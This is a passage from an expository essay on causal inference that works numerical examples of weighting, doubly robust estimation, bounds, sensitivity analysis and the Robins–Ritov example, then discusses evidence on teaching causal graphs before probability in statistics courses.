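The weight for an untreated person is 1/(1 − ê(zᵢ)). In the table of 1,000 people, if Z is severe illness before treatment, each treated severe case counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each treated mild case as 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted number of recoveries is 200 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 700, which gives the same rate of 0.70 as the adjustment formula. Weighting divides by P(x | z), the factor that the truncated factorisation deletes. It requires a correct model of that factor, and it becomes unstable when some probabilities are small, because a treated patient who had a 1% chance of treatment counts as 100 people.

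A *doubly robust* estimator uses both models:

μ̂(1) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ m̂(1, zᵢ) + xᵢ(yᵢ − m̂(1, zᵢ)) / ê(zᵢ) ].

The augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator starts with the outcome model's predictions and adds a weighted average of that model's errors among the treated. Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 58% recovery rate for every treated patient. It predicts 232 recoveries among the 400 treated severe cases, but 200 recovered, and 58 among the 100 treated mild cases, but 90 recovered. Each group's total error is divided by its probability of treatment, 0.8 for severe cases and 0.2 for mild ones. The correction is (−32/0.8 + 32/0.2)/1,000 = 0.12, which brings the estimate back to 0.70.

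| Outcome model | Treatment model | Estimated recovery if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.70 |
| Wrong: 58% for everyone | Correct | 0.70 |
| Correct | Wrong: 50% for everyone | 0.70 |
| Wrong: 58% for everyone | Wrong: 50% for everyone | 0.58 |

The estimator's large-sample bias is the average of (e − ê)(m − m̂)/ê, so it depends on the product of the two models' errors. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, consider this an advantage even in the usual case where both models are somewhat wrong. If ê is about one half and both models are off by 0.1, the bias is at most about 0.02. But double robustness does not protect against a missing confounder, because both models would leave it out.

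Zivich attributes much of the recent interest in machine learning for causal effects to the hope that it will make the models' assumptions more plausible. The errors of flexible methods shrink slowly as the sample grows, and the product form also helps with this. *Bayesian Semiparametric Causal Inference* (2025) proves that its doubly robust method is as precise in large samples as a method based on a simple correct model, if the product of the two errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 patients, 1/√n is 0.01. An error of 0.05 would be a serious problem on its own at that sample size, but the product of two such errors is only 0.0025.

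Researchers can test the whole procedure where a randomised trial provides a benchmark. Imbens and Xu (2025) revisit the economist Robert LaLonde's question of whether nonexperimental methods can reproduce the results of a trial of a job training program. If the procedure failed such a test, the result would not show whether the graph or the estimator was wrong.

### Bounds when the effect is not identified

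No estimator can solve the problem if the graph and the data don't determine the effect. Suppose nobody recorded Z in the table of 1,000 people, and treatment and recovery may have hidden common causes. Half the people were treated, and 58% of them recovered, compared with 72% of the untreated. Let a be the recovery rate the untreated would have had with the treatment, and b the rate the treated would have had without it. The effect is then

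0.5 × (0.58 + a) − 0.5 × (0.72 + b) = −0.07 + 0.5(a − b).

The data contain no information about a or b, which is why the earlier bounds on the effect were −0.57 and +0.43. If Z was severe illness, a is 0.82 and b is 0.48, which gives an effect of +0.10. If nothing confounded the treatment, a is 0.58 and b is 0.72, which gives −0.14. Zivich derives the general version of these bounds and notes that they always span 1, half the full range from −1 to 1, and always include zero. Without further assumptions, an observational study of this kind can therefore never rule out an average effect of zero.

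A *sensitivity analysis* adds an assumption about the unobserved rates and shows how the answer depends on it. One such assumption limits how much the treated and untreated groups would differ if both got the same treatment. If the limit is d, then a is within d of 0.58 and b is within d of 0.72, so the effect is within d of −0.14.

| Assumption | Range of the effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.57 to +0.43 |
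| The groups would differ by at most 10 points | −0.24 to −0.04 |
| The groups would differ by at most 24 points | −0.38 to +0.10 |
| The untreated would do at least as well as the treated | −0.14 to +0.43 |
| The treatment harms nobody | 0 to +0.43 |

With a limit of 10 points, every possible effect is harmful. But if Z was severe illness, the groups differ by 24 points and the treatment helps. We cannot tell from the data which limit is right. It is often more useful to report the smallest limit at which the conclusion could change, which is 14 points here. Readers who know how doctors chose the patients can then judge whether a difference of that size is plausible.

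A Bayesian would give a and b a prior distribution. If the prior treats all values of a and b as equally likely, and a and b as independent, the probability that the treatment helps is about 37%. As in the earlier examples, more data of the same kind would not change this figure. A frequentist who accepts the same graph and data but refuses to assign probabilities to a and b would consider the 37% meaningless and report only the range.

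Randomised trials can need bounds too. According to *Elucidating some common biases in randomized controlled trials using directed acyclic graphs*, when patients drop out, randomisation alone doesn't identify any of the three treatment effects the paper considers. If 10% of patients in each group drop out, each group's recovery rate is uncertain by 10 percentage points, so the bounds on the effect are 20 points wide. The paper suggests bounds and sensitivity analysis when assumptions about the missing patients are implausible.

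### The Robins–Ritov example

James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published an example in 1997 in which frequentists and Bayesians can reach different answers even though the quantity of interest is identified. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a simple version. A researcher knows perhaps 100,000 characteristics, X, for each of 1,000 people and wants to know what proportion of the population would have Y = 1. Y is expensive to measure, so the researcher flips a biased coin for each person to decide whether to measure it. The researcher chose the coin's probability, π(X), and so knows it exactly. A trial in which the chance of treatment depends on a patient's characteristics has the same structure, with treatment in place of measurement.

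The frequentist solution is to count each measured person with Y = 1 as 1/π(X) people, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average no matter how Y depends on X. Robins and Wasserman give a confidence interval that is valid at any sample size. For 10,000 people and selection probabilities of at least 0.2, it extends about 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate. In practice they recommend more refined versions, because the simple estimator can exceed 100% and uses X only through π(X).

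A Bayesian starts with the likelihood. Each person contributes a factor of π(X) or 1 − π(X), depending on the coin, and each measured person also contributes the probability of the observed Y given X. The factors involving π are known constants, so they cancel. If the prior for how Y depends on X does not involve π, the posterior does not depend on the selection probabilities. This follows the *likelihood principle*, according to which the likelihood function contains all the information in the data about the unknown parameters.

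Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, prove that ignoring π can lead to the wrong answer. A small invented example shows how their argument works. Take 1,600 people who all have different characteristics. Half have a selection probability of 3/4 and half of 1/4, in no pattern that anyone could guess from X. In population A, everyone has a 62.5% chance of Y = 1. In population B, each person's chance of Y = 1 equals their selection probability, so the average is 50%. The expected numbers are as follows:

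| Selection probability | Measured | Y = 1 in population A | Y = 1 in population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 600 of 800 | 375 | 450 |
| 1/4 | 200 of 800 | 125 | 50 |
| Everyone | 800 of 1,600 | 500 | 500 |

An analyst who ignores the selection probabilities sees 500 out of 800 in both cases and estimates 62.5%. Weighting by the inverse of the selection probabilities gives (375/0.75 + 125/0.25)/1,600 = 62.5% for A and (450/0.75 + 50/0.25)/1,600 = 50% for B, both correct.

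Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent, so no sample size guarantees a small error in every case. If π is unknown, no estimator is uniformly consistent without further assumptions. Since π is unknown in most observational studies, this is as much a problem for frequentists as for Bayesians.

*Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) concludes that trials have an advantage over observational studies even when every confounder has been measured. Both designs identify the effect, but only the trial has known treatment probabilities, which allow valid confidence intervals that narrow at the usual rate. Pearl's view that a trial is legitimate because it mimics the do-operator leaves out this advantage.

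Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, agree about trials and observational studies, but treat the complexity of real treatment probabilities as an empirical question. If doctors base their decisions on a few characteristics in a simple way, an observational study can estimate π well enough. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible way of choosing patients.

### Bayesian replies

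Many Bayesians would object that they need not ignore π. The economist Christopher Sims, to whom Robins and Wasserman were responding, suggested replacing each person's data with the single number RY/π(X), where R is 1 if Y was measured and 0 otherwise. An ordinary Bayesian analysis of these numbers gives nearly the same result as weighting. Robins and Wasserman call this "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone would discard data to imitate a frequentist estimator instead of using the estimator itself. Sims also pointed out that assuming similar people have similar chances of Y = 1 would improve the posterior. Robins and Wasserman answer that with 100,000 characteristics the assumed similarity would have to be extreme.

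Richardson and Rotnitzky describe a compromise that Robins had already proposed in 2004. The Bayesian sees only a summary of X that depends on π. In the example, the summary could be whether a person's selection probability was 3/4 or 1/4, which leaves the Bayesian only two rates to estimate. In population B these are 450/600 = 75% and 50/200 = 25%, and their average is the correct 50%.

The blog post *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) denies that Bayesian inference needs fixing. It argues that a posterior describes a model's parameters, and that connecting them to a population always takes extra information, which here is the selection mechanism. The post then combines the posterior with the known probabilities to get an estimator close to Horvitz–Thompson. But the weighting comes from taking a formula for strata that each contain many people and applying it to the actual counts,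 most of which are zero or one, and the posterior does not justify that step.

Linero's *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) gives a better reply, that the prior was unreasonable. Suppose there are a million kinds of people, half with one selection probability and half with the other, and the prior lets each kind's chance of Y = 1 be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others and of π. Each group's average then covers 500,000 independent values, so this prior, which seems to express ignorance, makes it almost certain that the two averages differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point. In population B they differ by 50 percentage points. The prior effectively rules out selection bias before any data are collected. Someone who thinks selection bias is possible should therefore use a prior in which Y can depend on the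 selection probability.

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same fact. With thousands of parameters, any convenient prior has strong implications that its user never considered, so Ritov doubts that a prior can represent someone's actual beliefs. He accepts that Bayesian methods can work well if someone designs the prior with the frequentist analysis in mind, but he regards such methods as frequentist procedures that use Bayesian technique. Ritov and colleagues had earlier built such a prior for this example, and it gave a good estimate of the population average but failed for other quantities, such as the average among people with high selection probabilities. Needing a new prior for each question is a serious defect if a prior is supposed to express what someone believes.

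Many Bayesians now build treatment probabilities into their methods. *Bayesian Doubly Robust Causal Inference via Posterior Coupling* (2025) estimates the outcome and treatment models separately, then uses the treatment model to compensate for errors in the outcome model. *Robust Bayesian Inference of Causal Effects via Randomization Distributions* (2025) builds on the probabilities that randomisation creates, as Fisher's test did. *Robust Semiparametric Inference for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2025) finds that a doubly robust posterior can still be biased and needs a further correction, because the outcome function is random under the posterior. All three judge their posteriors by frequentist standards. This makes the choice between schools less important for many applied problems, but it doesn't answer Ritov's question about what the prior means.

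### Stopping rules, model checks and p-values

The Robins–Ritov example concerns very complex models, but the schools also disagree about simple trials. Suppose researchers study pairs of similar patients and toss a coin to decide which patient in each pair gets a treatment. In 9 of 12 pairs, the treated patient recovers first. If the researchers had planned to study 12 pairs, the one-sided p-value is 0.073. If they had planned to continue until the untreated patient had recovered first in three pairs, the p-value is 0.033. Under both plans, the likelihood is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³, where θ is the probability that the treated patient recovers first. A Bayesian with a given prior therefore draws the same conclusion under either plan.

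A causal graph that covers the whole study, as Greenland recommends, would include an arrow from the early results to the decision to stop collecting data. Frequentists and Bayesians can both draw that arrow and still disagree about whether it matters for inference. Ritov is surprised that people have proposed Bayesian methods as a remedy for unreliable research, since one cause of the unreliability was that researchers collected data until the p-value fell below 5%. Ritov and colleagues show that in models with many parameters, for any prior, one can design a stopping rule that substantially biases the Bayesian estimates. A Bayesian can answer that the posterior is still right on average over the parameter values that are plausible under the prior. Frequentists want protection for each parameter value separately, and the graph provides no reason to prefer either standard.

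Checking models also remains a statistical task. In the example with the useless treatment, comparing the predicted and actual recovery rates at each age would show that a straight line doesn't fit. Greenland criticizes strict subjective Bayesianism for assuming that the prior and the likelihood capture all uncertainty, which leaves no room for discovering that the model is wrong. He also considers frequentism incomplete, and would teach both alongside causal models. Gelman was referring to this kind of work when he told Pearl that causal inference also needs models of data and measurement.

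The graph determines which variables to adjust for, and therefore what an estimate means. If the table of 1,000 people is treated as a sample, the recovery rates of 58% and 72% differ by far more than chance would explain, with a p-value of about 0.000003. This is strong evidence that the treatment does harm if Z is a complication of the treatment and nothing confounds treatment and recovery. If Z is instead severe illness before treatment, the p-value is strong evidence only of an association, and the researchers should report the adjusted effect of +0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.16.

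Under either graph, the p-value is not the probability that the two recovery rates are really equal. Calculating that probability would require a prior. Deciding whether to use the treatment would also require weighing its costs and side effects against the expected change in recovery.

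## Whether causal graphs should come first in teaching statistics

A student who can calculate the p-value of 0.000003 for the table of 1,000 people still needs causal knowledge to tell whether that value is evidence of harm. Greenland therefore wants students to learn about causes before p-values. In courses at the University of California, Los Angeles, Greenland taught logic, then causation, then probability. *Advancing statistics reform*, a 2022 set of Greenland's slides, lists an earlier talk titled "Cognition and causation before probability and inference".

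Logic came first because most of the students, including statistics majors, had never properly learned it and fell for simple fallacies in verbal arguments. Causation came next because Greenland thinks a probability model must be justified by how the data arose.

### What Greenland's classes can show

Greenland's students easily learned that a common cause or a mediator can carry an association between two variables, but their intuition about colliders was backwards. Greenland finds this unsurprising, because adjusting for a common cause removes a bias, whereas adjusting for a collider creates one.

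In the table of 1,000 people, adjusting for Z removes an error of 0.24 if Z is severe illness before treatment, but adds an error of the same size if Z is a collider that arose before treatment. A student taught that adjusting makes a comparison fairer will get the collider case wrong.

These classes can't show that beginners should start with causation, because all of the students had already taken basic statistics, and most had also taken a course in research methods. Greenland describes the teaching as partly retraining. The students' trouble with colliders may have come from earlier courses that presented adjustment as a remedy, or beginners may have the same trouble. Greenland reports that students were delighted with the course, but gives no test scores and no comparison with another class. Greenland says the curriculum for teaching causation first is still at an early stage.

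### Courses that add causal ideas

Other teachers have added causal graphs to existing courses without changing the order of topics as much. In *Causal Inference in Introductory Statistics Courses* (2020), Cummiskey, Adams and colleagues draw informal diagrams from the start of the course and teach the formal rules after discussing confounding. Students then use the rules to study smoking and lung function in 654 people aged 3 to 19.

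The smokers in these data have larger lung capacity than the non-smokers, and many students at first conclude that smoking is good for the lungs. But the smokers are also older. After adjusting for age and sex, students find that smokers' capacity is 0.15 liters lower, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.00.

Whether to adjust for height is a harder question. If smoking slows growth, height is a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. If parents who smoke have shorter children who are also more likely to smoke, height lies on a back-door path, and students without data on the parents need to adjust for it. Drawing both graphs makes the disagreement clear but doesn't settle it.

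This is a good lesson, but Cummiskey and colleagues offer it as teaching material and report no data on what students learned. The 654 people are the subjects of the lung study, not students in a class.

*Introducing Causal Inference Using Bayesian Networks and do-Calculus* (Lu, Zheng and Quinn, 2022) discusses a 2020 article in the same journal. The 2020 article's lessons use simulated data, so that students know the true effects and can see when a regression gets them wrong. In one simulation, more intelligent students study for less time, and each extra unit of study time raises the test score by 0.1. A regression that leaves out intelligence estimates this effect as −0.40, and one that includes it estimates +0.08. The only evidence that the lessons work is anecdotal reports from some senior researchers that the examples had helped them think more clearly.

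Lu and colleagues teach with software that displays a causal graph and updates the probabilities when a user fixes a variable. They have used two simple examples with first-year students, one with third-year business students, and two harder ones with graduate students. They say students received all five well, but give no measured results. Their approach requires students to know joint and conditional probability first, the reverse of Greenland's order.

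*Enhancing Economic Literacy through Causal Diagrams*, a 2025 study of an economics class, reports scores for the ten students who completed all three of its activities. All ten were better at identifying the direction of arrows in the second activity than in the first. They remained inconsistent at judging whether a cause raises or lowers its effect, and some still struggled to construct a diagram. The second activity used a smaller diagram and included passages from the textbook, so it may simply have been easier.

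### Reforming how regression is taught

In *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023) say they think statistics courses encourage a "true model myth", the belief that an analyst's main job is to find the model that best matches the process behind the data. They examined 57 papers published in three clinical journals in June 2022 and judged that 25 of the 36 that used regression misused it. Ten papers asked some version of "What are the important risk factors for this condition?" without making clear whether the aim was to predict the condition or to prevent it.

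A common mistake is to fit one regression and read every coefficient as an effect, which Daniel Westreich and Greenland named the "Table 2 fallacy". In the table of 1,000 people, a regression of recovery on X and Z gives coefficients of +0.10 for the treatment and −0.40 for Z. If nothing else confounds these variables, only one of the two coefficients is a total effect, and which one depends on the causal graph. If Z is a complication, −0.40 is its total effect on recovery, but the treatment's total effect is −0.14, not +0.10. If Z is severe illness before treatment, +0.10 is the treatment's total effect, but the total effect of severity is −0.34, because severe cases more often get a treatment that helps.

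Carlin and Moreno-Betancur would stop teaching regression as a separate course. Students would first learn to ask whether a question is descriptive, predictive or causal. They would then define the quantity they want, consider whether the study could reveal it, and only then choose a method of estimation. This order starts with the purpose of an analysis rather than with causation, and Carlin and Moreno-Betancur recommend teaching descriptive questions first because those are the easiest. Greenland would object that even an opinion poll depends on what causes people to respond. The two positions differ less in practice, because Carlin and Moreno-Betancur also want students to consider who declined to take part.

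Other statisticians have welcomed the proposal. In the commentary *Regression Models* (2025), Ambrogi, de Bin and colleagues call for efforts to improve both practice and teaching. Another commentary, *To Explain, to Predict, or to Describe* (2025), strongly supports what Carlin and Moreno-Betancur say about regression. Their review of journals is good evidence that many researchers use regression badly, at least by the reviewers' own standards, but it can't show whether those researchers would have done better after a different course.

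### What curriculum guidelines recommend

The American Statistical Association's 2016 guidelines for introductory college courses make statistical thinking the main goal. Cummiskey and colleagues report that the guidelines recommend having students work with real data, take part in whole investigations and think about several variables at once, with less emphasis on probability theory. The guidelines also call for students to explain why randomness matters in designing a study and in drawing causal conclusions from it. In its 2020 guidelines for schools, the association expects students at the middle of three levels to interpret results "with an eye toward inferences of causation". Lu and colleagues note that students at the same level also learn about joint and conditional probabilities from tables of counts.

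A teacher could follow these recommendations with or without causal graphs. The recommendations support teaching about causes early, but they don't make causation the basis for probability.

### The case against starting with graphs

Graphs could make students too confident, because a neat diagram is a kind of explanation and explanations are persuasive. Myint and colleagues (2018) state their finding in their title, *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*. They did not study graphs, so this evidence is indirect, but some of the published lessons also give reason to worry.

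Lu and colleagues tell beginners that they can think of intervening on sex as removing all the men or all the women from a group, which is actually conditioning. The mistake does no harm in their first example, where both operations give the same answer. But in their version of the smoking example, they "intervene" on smoking in the software, and the people in the model become older. Making everyone smoke would not change anyone's age; the people are older because the software has selected the existing smokers. Lu and colleagues see that smoking can't affect age, but they treat the shift as a consequence of intervening and then fix age and sex to remove it. If teachers can confuse the two operations while using a causal graph, students probably will too.

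Simplified definitions also cause problems. Cummiskey and colleagues define a collider as an effect of both the treatment and the outcome. A student who learned only this definition would miss colliders that arise before treatment or have other causes, such as newsletter readership in the earlier survey example. Greenland criticizes most introductions to causal diagrams, including some he helped write, for not stressing how people were selected into the data.

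Another objection is that students need probability to understand what a graph implies. They can draw a graph without it, but to check the graph against data they have to know which independences the missing arrows imply. Greenland himself describes each missing arrow as a large set of assumptions about a joint distribution. The objection is strong against teaching the whole theory of causal graphs before any probability, but weak against using graphs in the first week, because students can learn about independence from simple counts, such as those in the example of the car that fails to start.

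Teachers can also explain experiments without graphs. Lock Morgan (2019), in *Teaching Introductory Students How to Evaluate Evidence*, asks students to consider three explanations when group A does better than group B: A causes better outcomes, the groups differed from the start, or the result is due to chance. To argue for the causal explanation, students need evidence against the other two, which random assignment and a significance test can provide.

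It is less clear that such teaching makes students cautious about causal claims. Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal language and statistics instruction*, studied a large introductory course that stressed randomisation and confounding in nearly every assignment. They gave students short descriptions of invented findings, such as a link between vaping and anxiety, and randomised the wording. Students rated from 0 to 100 their confidence that one thing had caused the other. Hill and colleagues analysed answers from 661 students at the start of the course and 473 near the end.

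Saying that vaping "caused" anxiety raised the ratings by only about seven points, compared with giving a skeptic's alternative explanation. The topic mattered much more, with differences of up to nearly 40 points. With the skeptical wording, the average rating was 54 at the start of the course and 59 near the end, but the topics were different each time, so the rise doesn't mean that the course made students more credulous. Hill and colleagues randomised the wording and not the teaching, so they can't say whether causal graphs would have helped. But their results suggest that students rely heavily on what they already believe about a topic, and a student who draws a graph from those beliefs may just draw the arrow they expected.

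### Teaching causation early or as the foundation

Most of the good arguments for causal graphs support teaching them early. Students have to decide what to adjust for as soon as they learn regression, and they hear about study design even sooner, in the first two weeks of the course that Hill and colleagues studied. A teacher can introduce simple graphs at that point and still teach probability in the usual way. Cummiskey and colleagues do roughly this and estimate that an instructor can teach the rules for drawing and reading a diagram in one lesson.

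Making causation the foundation is a bigger change. Students would learn to derive a probability model from a causal account of the data. As the example of tossing a coin against a wall showed, this derivation still needs an assumption about probability, so a teacher who promised to derive probability from causes alone would mislead the class. The best order for learning a subject can also differ from its logical order. Children learn to count long before they learn axioms for arithmetic, and people don't treat this as evidence against the axioms.

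### A trial that could decide the matter

In *Condemning Statistics*, a set of slides from 2019, Greenland complained that few people pushing reform had tested their ideas by comparing the effects on practice. He warned that reforms, like medicines, can have severe side effects. The same standard should apply to teaching causation first. A useful trial would randomise beginners to three versions of a course:

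| Version | Order | How students represent causes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probability, then causation | Words and tables |
| B | Probability, then causation | Graphs |
| C | Causation, then probability | Graphs |

All three versions would begin with the same lessons in logic and spend the same number of hours on each subject. Comparing A with B would test the effect of the graphs, and comparing B with C would test the effect of the teaching order.

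In the final test, students should read descriptions of unfamiliar studies in ordinary language and decide what to adjust for. The test should include common causes, mediators and colliders, as well as studies that can't answer the question. Students should also say how sure they are, so that researchers can measure false confidence. Questions about p-values, confidence intervals and conditional probability would show whether learning about causes had left students weaker in other skills. A second test a year later would show how much they remembered.

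The trial would have to be large. Suppose researchers randomise whole sections of 90 students, and 5% of the variation in scores is between sections. Each section then provides as much information as about 17 independent students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions, researchers would need about 24 sections for each version. Three versions would require 72 sections and roughly 6,500 students, far more than the nine sections in the course that Hill and colleagues studied. Randomising individual students to online versions of the course would require only about 1,200 students.

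If students did better in version B than in version A, but no better in version C than in version B, teachers should use graphs but would have no reason to move probability to the end. Greenland's order would have good support if students in version C made better causal judgments than those in version B and understood probability at least as well.
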